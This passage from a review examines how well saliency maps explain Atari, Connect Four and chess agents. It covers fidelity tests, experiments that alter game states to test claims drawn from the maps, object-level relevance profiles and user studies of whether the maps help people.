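The same weakness lets someone tamper with explanations. A network can behave normally on every real input and arbitrarily on all others. A map that relies on those other inputs will then change even though the network behaves the same in use. Wäldchen and colleagues list demonstrations of this against gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, Grad-CAM and methods based on Shapley values.

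A better fill reduces the problem. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), for example, uses reference values that can be set to suit each game. But filling pixels with the exact background colour can still leave half a paddle on a Pong screen.

### A Connect Four agent trained on hidden colours

Wäldchen and colleagues address this by making incomplete inputs a normal part of the game. In Connect Four, two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. The network receives three grids, which mark one player's pieces, the other player's pieces and the empty squares. To hide a piece's colour, the program sets that square to zero in the first two grids. The third grid still shows that the square is occupied, so the agent can always tell which moves are legal.

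They trained agents with PPO through self-play and hid a random share of the colours on every turn. For one agent the share varied between 0 and 50%, for another between 0 and 100%, and a third always saw everything. Hiding colours cost some strength. Against an opponent that used tree search with 1,000 simulated games per move, the fully informed agent won 93.6% of its games, the 50% agent 66.0% and the 100% agent 46.9%. The researchers themselves still couldn't beat the 50% agent, and they used it for the comparison. (This is the limit on hidden features that Beechey and colleagues object to.)

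Each saliency method then played as half of a team:

1. The method receives the full board and explains the move the agent would most probably make.
2. It ranks the pieces by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign.
3. The agent sees the colours of the top half and only the positions of the rest.
4. The agent moves, and the other team does the same with its own method.

Both teams use the same agent, so the team with the better saliency method should win more often. The agent trained on boards with up to half the colours hidden, so the partly hidden boards in the test resemble those it saw in training. Every pair of teams played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. The teams included one that saw the whole board and one that revealed colours at random.

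| Method choosing the colours | Wins against random choice | Wins against SmoothGrad | Wins against the full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 87.1% | 74.2% | 26.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 86.1% | 76.5% | 25.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe search | 84.8% | 74.2% | 29.4% |
| Gradient | 81.9% | 68.6% | 21.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 81.0% | 67.7% | 16.7% |
| Deep Taylor | 80.5% | 68.1% | 22.6% |
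| SmoothGrad | 67.6% | – | 11.3% |

DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values in a single backward pass by comparing each layer's activity with a baseline. Deep Taylor is related to layer-wise relevance propagation. The Frank-Wolfe method searches for a small set of colours that keeps the probability of the chosen move unchanged. The top three methods were practically tied, each winning between 49.6% and 50.4% of its games against the other two.

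SmoothGrad came last in Wäldchen and colleagues' comparison, though its win rate was still clearly better than that of random choice. They suggest this is because adding noise to a board doesn't produce other valid boards. In Connect Four, an entry of 0.3 in a grid of zeros and ones has no meaning. A slightly brighter pixel in an Atari frame is less strange, so SmoothGrad may do better on Atari agents.

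A map does well in the tournament if it reveals colours that help the agent play well, which isn't quite the same as revealing why the agent preferred a move. Wäldchen and colleagues came closer to measuring that in a second test, using 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% confident in a winning move. The three pieces that the move turns into a line of four are very likely the reason for it, so the researchers counted how many of those pieces were among the three that each method scored highest.

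Shapley values were expected to do well here, since an agent trained on hidden colours can supply the partial inputs that the formula requires. Estimated from about 26,500 random orders per position, they found at least two of the three pieces in at least 75% of positions when no more than half the colours were hidden. But DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation did much better, although none of them has the same theoretical backing.

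Wäldchen and colleagues blame the agent's training. When most of the colours are hidden, no move is clearly best, so the agent should spread its probability evenly across moves. But the part of the training objective that encourages this was too weak, and the policy became essentially random on many such boards. Shapley values average over these boards along with the informative ones. This explains why the results got worse when the calculation included boards with more than half the colours hidden, even for the agent trained on such boards. It may not explain the whole gap, because the restricted version avoided those boards and still found fewer than two of the pieces in up to a quarter of positions. Wäldchen and colleagues propose training a Q-network instead, since even with almost no information it can sensibly estimate a roughly even chance of winning.

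The approach doesn't extend easily to other games. In chess, an agent needs the type and colour of a piece to determine which moves are legal. An Atari frame has thousands of pixels, and an agent can often infer a hidden one from its neighbours, so hiding pixels at random would remove little information.

### Chess positions with an answer from the rules

Three players marked the important pieces in the puzzles used to test SARFA. Mücke and Pfahler, in *Check Mate* (2022), let the rules of chess do the marking. They took 30 million positions from games that people played on the website Lichess, divided almost equally among three classes, and generated a mask of important squares for each class:

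- **No check:** every square the opponent controls. The king isn't on any of them.
- **Check:** the starting and target squares of every legal move, which prove that the position isn't checkmate.
- **Checkmate:** every piece that is essential to the mate, meaning that the position would no longer be checkmate without it.

These masks are called "near ground truth" because other explanations would be equally valid. For example, the mask for check leaves out the piece giving check unless the player can capture it, so a map that marks that piece, as most chess players would, may lose points.

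Mücke and Pfahler trained a convolutional network to sort positions into the three classes, which it did with 99.02% accuracy on new examples. It is a classifier and doesn't choose moves. They then applied seven attribution methods to it, reduced each map to one value per square, and measured its distance from the mask. The correlation distance compares only the pattern, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no relation. The Euclidean distance also depends on the size of the scores. For checkmate, the averages were:

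| Method | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time (ablation, occlusion) | 0.05 | 10.22 |
| Input times gradient | 0.28 | 4.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 2.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.39 | 29.27 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (last layer) | 0.40 | 11.70 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (first layer) | 0.41 | 3.01 |
| Gradient | 0.53 | 14.17 |

Mücke and Pfahler conclude that guided Grad-CAM was closest to the masks overall and integrated gradients was closest for checkmate. These conclusions depend on distances that penalize large scores. The masks contain only zeros and ones, so a map with exactly the right pattern but scores of 10 would be far from the mask, while a blank map would be close. For a checkmate with six essential pieces, a blank map has a Euclidean distance of √6 ≈ 2.45, which is lower than any method's average.

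Guided Grad-CAM may have produced blank or nearly blank first-layer maps on positions without check. At the worst square, these maps differed from the mask by 1.004 on average, whereas a blank map would differ by exactly 1. The results also omit the correlation, which can't be calculated for a blank map.

On checkmate, removing inputs one at a time produced maps that correlated with the mask far better than those of the other methods. This is partly because the mask consists of the pieces whose removal ends the checkmate, and a classifier that is right 99% of the time will usually classify the position correctly once one of them is removed. The result still helps in interpreting the other maps. In one example, several gradient-based maps marked the mated king and the attacking queen but hardly marked two pawns that were essential to the mate. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the maps reflect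 a simple association between checkmate and a queen near the king. But if removing essential pieces generally changes the network's output, the network has learned more than that association, and the gradient-based maps don't show it.

For positions without check, no method's pattern resembled the mask, with correlation distances between 0.91 and 1.05. The rules of chess determine which squares matter, but the network may recognize these positions by something other than the squares the opponent controls. If so, an accurate map would also fail the test.

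### What the tests agree on

The tests cover different methods and networks, but a few methods appear in more than one.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | Connect Four | Checkmate, by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Middle group | Worst |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Top group | Middle |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Not entered | Fairly good |
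| Covering or removing one part at a time | Map changes | Not entered | Best, partly by construction |

No method does best on every test. Across the tests, a map's appearance is a poor guide to its fidelity. One map still showed the bird's outline after the network was ruined, and the bird's head in the other photograph came from the map itself. How the methods rank also depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as the fill, the output being explained and the distance measure.

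Guided backpropagation's results are the hardest to reconcile. It failed the weight randomization test on image classifiers, yet it was among the best methods at choosing which piece colours to show a Connect Four agent. It might have passed the test on that agent, since the networks differ and Wäldchen and colleagues don't report randomizing the agent's weights. Alternatively, it may mark whatever patterns a network detects, largely regardless of the decision, as Rosynski and colleagues found in Atari games. That could be enough to do well in Connect Four, where a line of three pieces matters to almost any move. Randomizing the agent's output layer and repeating the tournament would help separate the two explanations. If guided backpropagation still chose the same colours, its success would depend little on how the agent picks its moves.

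## Changing the game to test what a map seems to show

A saliency map can pass every fidelity test and still mislead the person interpreting it. Suppose a map of a Breakout agent marks a gap in the wall, and hiding the gap changes the agent's output. An agent that aims at gaps could produce this map, but so could one that responds only to that part of the screen. Moving the gap would distinguish the two. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen ran tests of this kind and surveyed how often other researchers had done so.

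### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make claims about agents, 46 in all. Every claim treats the marked area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explain what the agent is doing. Only three come with further evidence. For two of these, the evidence is Annasamy and Sycara's tests with the extra pellet and the upside-down triangle of ships. For the third, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched it play several games, and it died mainly of suffocation.

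The survey gives a few papers a lot of weight. Yang and colleagues alone account for 17 of the 46 claims, and the count leaves out the experiment in which Mott and colleagues pasted fish into Seaquest. Most of the explanations would still be untested after correcting for both problems.

Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims can't be tested. Their example is Zahavy and colleagues' statement that a Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy, since it is unclear what observation would refute a "misunderstanding". Rewording the claim could probably make it testable. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should hardly change its Q-values.

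### Altering the game instead of the picture

An Atari game keeps its state in memory, draws a picture from it and passes the picture to the agent. Most saliency methods change the picture after the game has drawn it, which is why they can produce screens that never occur in play. Atrey and colleagues change the state instead and let the game draw the new picture. They distinguish three kinds of change:

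| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Blurring part of the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the Breakout wall |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causality and describes a treatment that accidentally alters something else that matters. Whether a change is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Sliding the Breakout wall sideways keeps the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle.

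To make claims testable, they recommend a fixed form:

*[concepts X] are salient ⇒ the agent has learned [representation R], resulting in [behaviour B]*

If the agent has learned R, X should stay salient after any change to the game that preserves X. If X stops being salient, the claim that the agent has learned R is doubtful. X staying salient gives the claim some support, but researchers still have to check the agent's behaviour separately.

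The standard software for running Atari games doesn't let researchers edit a game in this way. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) therefore rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders to let researchers pause a game, change its state and resume. To check that the copies were close enough, they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on both versions, and found similar scores and rankings. Atrey and colleagues used agents trained with A2C and the Toybox versions of Breakout and Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object maps of each altered game.

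### Moving the Breakout tunnel

The first claim the team tested was the popular one that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball there. In the original frame, the saliency map strongly marked a gap in the wall. The saliency around the gap faded when the team slid the wall to the left and grew when they slid it to the right.

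The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the gap might have explained the difference. The team therefore also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still didn't follow the gap. Mirroring the wall, with or without the ball and paddle, didn't produce a mirrored map either. The saliency depended at least partly on the gap's position on the screen.

This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. It doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels where it usually digs them, because the team measured saliency and not where the ball went.

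Tosch and colleagues measured the behaviour of a PPO agent. They removed all but one brick from a column, so that hitting the last brick would complete a tunnel, and recorded how long the agent took to hit it. They repeated this for every brick in the wall. If the agent could build tunnels, its times should show some symmetry, for instance between the left and right sides. This agent cleared a column in the centre very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left a little more slowly. The rest took about equally long. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent seemed to send the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like, much as Nikulin and colleagues suspected of their Sparse agent.

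### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, as in Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often marked the score display as strongly as the player's character. The game is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to track how far it has come along a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide and therefore follows similar paths in every game.

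The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and averaged 50 samples of each over the first 1,000 steps. Every change lowered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score display stayed close to normal over time. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

| Displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
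|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5–20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even at the strongest correlation, 0.286, the two changes share only about 8% of their variation. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, because very different results occurred with nearly the same saliency.

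They also write that only one of the four object-map correlations is statistically significant, but by their own figures three are (all except the fixed score). This discrepancy matters little, because successive steps of a game aren't independent, which makes such tests unreliable. Some of the correlation may come from how they handled deaths. When an agent died, they froze its reward and set its saliency to zero, so early deaths lowered both.

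The result partly supports the maps. They marked the score as important, and changing it did make the agent play worse, so they had identified something the agent depended on. Few people would have guessed that without the maps. But the maps didn't show what the agent used the score for or which changes would do the most harm. An object map measures the effect of hiding the score, which can be equally large whether the displayed score is 50 or 3,000.

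### Moving the enemies closer

In the third case, enemies near the player seemed to be more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. To check whether the pattern was real, Atrey and colleagues first correlated the object saliency of each of the five enemies with that enemy's distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured again. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies are more salient.

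| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would match the reported p-value of 0.35.)

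On the object maps, the apparent pattern was mostly absent. Only enemy 4 clearly became more salient as it approached, and enemy 3 became less salient. On the blur maps, however, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were near, as the claim predicts. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for the blur method in these experiments, but that is true only for the moved enemies, and even then not for enemy 1. The association in ordinary play may therefore come from something that tends to occur when enemies are near, such as a certain stage of the game. For the gradient maps, every figure for the moved enemies is exactly zero, including the p-values, which suggests that the calculation failed.

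Tosch and colleagues suggest that an Amidar agent might not need to watch its enemies because they follow fixed loops, so the agent can survive by learning a route that avoids them. When the team changed how the enemies moved, placed them near the player and disabled the player's jump, the agent died quickly, but it didn't when the enemies kept to their usual loops. The team concluded that agents may have memorized the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

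### How much three cases can establish

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Later work has largely accepted this, and Saulières refers readers to their paper for a detailed analysis of how such maps are used. But the paper's experiments cover only two games, one training algorithm and three claims. The team devised two of those claims after watching the maps, and three claims are too few to show how often explanations based on saliency maps are wrong.

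These experiments do not show that the saliency maps were inaccurate. If a Breakout agent has no general concept of a tunnel, an accurate map should change when the tunnel moves. In that case, the mistake is in the interpretation of the map.

The conclusion is still sound if it means only that a map can't establish by itself what an agent has learned. One map that fits two explanations is enough to show this, and the Breakout agent provides one. The paper also concludes, more strongly, that saliency maps can't be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour. Supporting that conclusion would require tests on many more agents and games, and a count of how many claims based on maps survive them.

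*A Differentiable Atari VCS* repeats the verdict and adds that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the hint-pixel experiment, where they had planted the answer themselves. It proposes testing attribution methods on the Atari console, whose workings are completely known. It presents two emulators that reproduce the memory and screen exactly in 64 games and also provide gradients. Researchers can use an attribution method to identify which byte of a game's program influences a pixel, then check the result against the program. This could expose a bad attribution method, but it wouldn't show what a trained agent had learned.

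### Adding up relevance by object

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues accept the criticism and try to make saliency maps reliable enough to use as measurements. They add up the saliency on each object, compare agents trained under different conditions, follow the totals throughout training, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods, and check the results against behaviour.

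They call the totals a hierarchical attention profile, or h-profile, although their agents have no attention layers. The main version uses layer-wise relevance propagation:

1. Choose 50 inputs of four frames each, in which every object is visible and none overlap.
2. Propagate relevance from the output back to the last hidden layer, and keep the units that together hold 90% of it.
3. For each of these units, propagate relevance back to the pixels and add it up within each object.
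4. Weight each unit's totals by its own relevance, add them up, and average over the 50 inputs.

In symbols, the profile of object o is

h(o) = average over inputs of Σ_k R_k × R_o⁽ᵏ⁾

where R_k is the relevance of unit k, and R_o⁽ᵏ⁾ is the relevance that unit k passes to the object's pixels. Suppose there are two units, with relevance 0.6 and 0.4. The first passes 0.5 to the ball and 0.3 to the bricks, and the second passes 0.1 and 0.7. The ball gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the bricks get 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46.

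Unlike Lapuschkin and colleagues' ratio, the profile doesn't correct for size, so it favors a wall of bricks over a ball. Beylier and colleagues compare agents on the same frames, so this bias is the same for every agent. Reusing the frames throughout training also helps with the edge-detector problem, because edges in a fixed picture can't explain why an object's share rises over time.

### Recolouring the bricks

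Researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. In Breakout, relevance first moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN agents ended with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents.

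If those shares reflect what the agents depend on, changing the look of the bricks should hurt the first pair more. Beylier and colleagues recoloured them and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training, which means that they lost nearly everything. For A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. As a control, the team recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels, and none of the agents played measurably worse. The difference doesn't come from skill either, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, roughly the same as A2C and PPO. (DQN levelled off at about 200.)

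This test could have shown the profile to be wrong, and its control rules out the explanation that any large colour change disrupts a DQN. The result is therefore better evidence than most interpretations of Atari maps.

The team also tested whether replay memory was a cause. DQN and QR-DQN use a replay memory, while A2C and PPO learn from recent play. Increasing the memory's size from 100 moves to 1 million raised the share of relevance on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else probably contributes. Each setting had only three agents.

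The four algorithms also had distinct profiles in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Beylier and colleagues measured how distinct the profiles were with a statistic that is 0 when the groups can't be told apart and 1 when they are completely separate. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 over the four games. But they recoloured objects only in Breakout, so the behavioural evidence comes from a single game.

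### Pong with two balls

For more control, they built their own version of Pong and trained A2C agents on three variants. The first had one ball. The second added another ball that never affected the reward. In the third, the agent also earned 1 point each time it hit the second ball and lost 1 each time it missed.

Agents in the second variant gave more relevance to the original ball, and agents in the third gave more to the added one. The team then put 20 agents from each variant through 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher relevance. Agents from the second variant still sometimes chose the worthless ball, which also had some relevance in their profiles. Someone looking only at the score would have missed this wasted effort.

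The choices match the profile, but the reward could explain both. An agent that earns points for hitting a ball will learn to go to it and will need to see where it is. The trials therefore don't show that relevance predicts behaviour beyond what the reward predicts. An agent that had learned to avoid a ball would also need to see it, so its profile might look much the same.

Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with the balls' colours swapped, compared the profiles, and reported that the preferences were unchanged. They take this as evidence that the agents don't rely on colour. The result shows that agents can learn to follow a ball of either colour, but it doesn't show that an already trained agent would cope with a swap.

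### What the profile depends on

The main results held when gradients, SmoothGrad or blurring replaced layer-wise relevance propagation, though the percentages varied. All three methods gave the bricks a large share of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN, but SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share for A2C and PPO. In the custom Pong, the three alternatives put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put most of it on the objects. The team sees this as a reason to prefer relevance propagation. It does make the profiles clearer, but nobody knows how much the background mattered to these agents.

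Object size also affects the profile. Doubling the ball's size raised its share even before training began, so a figure such as 60% means little without another agent's figure for comparison.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an object and label its pixels. In Atari games, the labels for moving objects come from the console's memory. Relations are harder to label, and Beylier and colleagues say the profile may obscure distances and speeds. This matters in Pong, where the relation between two objects misled earlier readers of the maps.

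### The opponent's paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes how an agent with readable reasoning, rather than a saliency map, revealed that Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. The agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and then chooses a move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

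The researchers then compared the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball and found a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

Ordinary PPO and DQN agents had learned the same shortcut. When the opponent was invisible but still playing, their performance fell to about the level of random play. Their saliency maps had marked the opponent's paddle, which hinted at the shortcut but was equally consistent with an agent that aims past the opponent.

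Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested the shortcut in a second way with *HackAtari*, which changes the original games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is. A PPO agent's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. An agent trained on the altered game reached 18.1, so the game hadn't become harder.

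The agent still did better than random play, which scored −20.1, so it may have made some use of the ball. Some of the loss could also come from unfamiliarity, because in training the agent rarely or never saw a motionless opponent while the ball approached. This risk is hard to avoid when two things are almost perfectly correlated in the normal game. But hiding the opponent and freezing it are unfamiliar in different ways, and both made the agents fail as they would if they relied on the shortcut.

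Removing the opponent from the list of objects let the agent with the decision tree learn to play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent.

### When an easier game lowers the score

Delfosse and colleagues altered several other games and tested both PPO agents and people on them. The agents had trained for 10 million frames, and each human average comes from at least three players.

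| Change | PPO: normal → altered | PPO trained on the altered game | People: normal → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 → 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 → 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |

The drop in Ms. Pac-Man suggests that the agent had memorized routes through one maze, so highlighted corridors may not be a sign of planning.

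Kangaroo needs a different explanation, because even the agent trained on the altered game scored nothing. The player is supposed to climb to a captured joey, but fighting monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points. An agent that has learned only to fight cannot score once the monkeys are gone. A saliency map that highlighted the monkeys would look sensible, since they are dangerous, but it wouldn't show that the agent wasn't trying to reach the joey.

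Blüml and colleagues expanded HackAtari to more than 224 variations of 33 games. They concentrated on changes that make a game easier, so that added difficulty can't explain a lower score. About 130 people played 15 games and one variation of each. Their scores rose in 13 of the games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The deep agents' scores fell sharply in most of the 15. Even IMPALA, which has a larger network and handled the changes best of the deep agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of them. New colours didn't hurt agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels, but most gameplay changes did.

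Blüml and colleagues take these losses as evidence that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts. They can identify the shortcut in Pong, but in many of the other games a lower score shows only that the agent depended on something that changed, which might have been a specific false cue or the familiar look of the game. Their argument against saliency maps also relies on Pong. Breakout with recoloured bricks is a counterexample, because the relevance totals there did point to the feature that made the agents fail when it was changed.

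## Whether saliency maps help people understand an agent

The interpretations of Atari agents discussed so far came from researchers, who know how such agents work. Other teams have shown saliency maps to students, chess players and paid online participants to find out whether the maps help them too. Such user studies are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

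*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, such as predict the agent's next action, and not only whether they find it clear. A map that helps with one task may still be useless for another.

### Spotting a flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students a video of the overfit Breakout agent, which could read the expert's move from the hint pixels, and a video of the control agent, whose hint pixels were random. The students watched both videos without saliency maps and answered questions, then watched them again with maps and answered again.

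| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. The maps probably caused much of this increase, because students who changed their answers generally said they did so after seeing that the overfit agent attended to "the green dots". However, everyone saw the maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may also have helped. Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test.

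The planted flaw was also unusually easy to see, because a viewer only had to notice a highlight in an odd place. Even so, 21 students said the overfit agent mainly used the hint pixels, while only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three students saw what the agent relied on without concluding it was a weakness. A Pong agent's reliance on its opponent's paddle would be much harder to recognize as a flaw, because a highlight on the paddle looks sensible.

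### Choosing which moments to show

A saliency map explains a single frame, so describing an agent's general behaviour with maps requires choosing which frames to show. A strategy summary is a short video of selected moments from an agent's play. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested summaries and saliency maps together on three DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man. One agent had the normal reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills (which make the ghosts edible), and one had an extra penalty for being caught.

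The summaries came from an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Its original version rates each state by how much a bad move there would cost:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), over all actions a

The algorithm keeps the states with the highest ratings and the steps around them, and leaves out near-duplicate scenes. In two earlier experiments with 88 participants in total, such summaries helped people pick the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents more often than randomly chosen clips did.

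The Atari game has nine joystick actions, and two of the three agents strongly avoided some of them, so their lowest Q-values meant little. Huber and colleagues therefore replaced the gap between the best and worst actions with the gap between the best and second-best. This formula can miss important moments when two actions have the same effect. If left and up-left both lead away from a ghost and have Q-values of 10, while right leads into it and has a Q-value of 2, the original formula gives 8 but the new one gives 0.

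Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw video of either important or random moments, either with or without saliency maps. The maps came from Huber, Schiller and André's sparse form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Participants compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus if the agent they chose scored more points. The researchers used these choices to measure whether people trusted the right agent. Participants also selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones.

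| Video | Better agent chosen | Object score | Satisfaction with the object task (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random moments with maps | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Important moments with maps | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Choosing important moments improved participants' comparisons more than adding saliency maps did. Without maps, showing important moments instead of random ones raised the share of correct comparisons from 54%, barely above guessing, to 70% (p = 0.014). Adding maps to random moments raised the share from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062), while adding them to important moments made almost no difference (p = 0.307). Huber and colleagues call the result for random moments marginally significant. But their p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided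 tests would roughly double the p-values.

Maps didn't help people identify the important objects either. With randomly chosen moments, the object score was half as high with maps as without. The reported p-value of 0.965 is from a one-sided test for improvement, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. The maps may have misled some participants, although this was only one of several comparisons and the team hadn't predicted the result. Huber and colleagues suspect that the agents didn't attend directly to the objects they were trained to pursue. If so, an accurate map of the power-pill agent wouldn't show that it was pursuing power pills.

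### Describing a strategy in words

Saliency maps did somewhat better when Huber and colleagues asked participants to describe each agent's strategy. Among participants who saw important moments, descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from participants who wrote that the agent focused on the area around Pac-Man. The maps highlighted that area, so some of these participants may simply have described the map.

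Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with another kind of explanation, reward decomposition. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank and must attack one of four objects on each turn. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and adds them up:

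Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

A bar chart of the six parts of the Q-value shows what the agent expects to gain and lose from each action. To make the saliency maps, the team changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and measured the effect on each part.

The 124 participants were mostly students with no training in AI. Each saw maps, bars, both or neither while following the agent through 14 decisions, and then described how it worked. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, people who had seen bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the evidence that maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

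The bars also helped people notice a flaw in the agent. It expected heavy losses from attacking its own side, even though it attacked its own side only when it had no other choice. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. Of the 15 participants who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. Anderson and colleagues credit the maps with helping people notice this, but about half of all participants saw maps, so chance alone would give seven or eight.

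The researchers' description of the maps may have affected the results. They told participants that a map is "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", but these maps measure how much an output changes when an object changes, not where the agent looks.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) later combined the more successful parts of both studies by adding reward bars to strategy summaries and leaving out saliency maps.

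### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. Over ten clips, people predicted the move correctly 58.0% of the time with maps and 56.5% with screenshots, which isn't a significant difference.

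The maps replaced the screenshots, so people who saw them had less information about the walls and the identity of each object. Iyer and colleagues take the equal scores as a sign that both kinds of picture are useful. However, both groups had already watched the clip. The last map also seems to come from the moment of decision. If so, it explained the move that participants had to predict, and it should have given them a larger advantage if they could easily read such maps. In a separate task, participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to a clip they had just watched and were right only 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

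The results varied widely between clips, which the averages don't show. The screenshot group did better on one clip and the map group on two. In one of those two, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted left, almost all because of the cherry. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted down, and their explanations focused on the highlighted pellets. This suggests that maps are most useful when an agent ignores something a person would want.

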